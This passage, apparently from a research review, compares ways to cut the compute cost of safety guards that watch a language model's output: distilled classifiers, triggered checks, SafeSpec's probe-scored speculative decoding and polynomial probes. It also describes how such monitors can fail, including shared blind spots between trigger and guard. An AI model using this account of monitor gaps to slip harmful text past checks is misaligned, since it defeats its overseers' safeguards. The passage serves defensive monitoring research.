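No published study seems to combine a distilled guard with a dynamic schedule and measure their combined savings. Na points out that a guard that uses a hundredth of the compute per call allows more frequent checks, but presents this as a benefit of LeanGuard rather than as an experimental result.

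Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the closest system, *SafeSpec*, for speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next segment of a reply, and the large watched model scores the segment's quality. During that pass, a small classifier reads the watched model's activations at the end of the segment and scores the segment's safety. Xu and colleagues trained this classifier on verdicts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, so it is a distilled guard in the form of a probe.

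When a segment scores too low on safety, SafeSpec deletes it, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and drafts several replacements. It keeps the one with the highest safety score. SafeSpec schedules this repair dynamically, but its classifier still checks every segment. On Qwen3-32B, the paper reports 15% lower attack success and generation 2.06 times as fast on harmless requests. The speedup comes from speculative decoding, so it doesn't measure savings from the distilled classifier or the triggered repair.

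*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) varies how much computation a check uses rather than when it runs. Its classifier is a polynomial in the monitored model's activations. The software can stop after the first few terms for an easy input and compute more for a difficult one.

The two savings also overlap, because a trigger saves less when the guard is already small. Suppose a watched model with 70 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and a guard re-reads the prefix every 100 tokens. By the usual formula, a guard with 8 billion parameters adds 63% to the computation, and a trigger that removed three quarters of that would save 47 percentage points. A distilled guard with 435 million parameters adds only 3.4%, so the same trigger would save about 2.6 points. *PGuard* produces a risk score for each token and could supply the trigger's signal, but it would cancel this smaller saving if it added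 more than about 2.6% to the computation. A linear probe needs much less computation and would preserve most of the saving.

Triggered checks may also change the guard's accuracy. A trigger selects prefixes that look suspicious, so the distilled guard would judge mostly borderline text, where small guards tend to raise more false alarms than their teachers. Its results on ordinary test sets might not predict its accuracy on such text. If the trigger and the guard learned from the same teacher, they might also miss the same kinds of harm, in which case a forced check would often fail to catch what the trigger missed.
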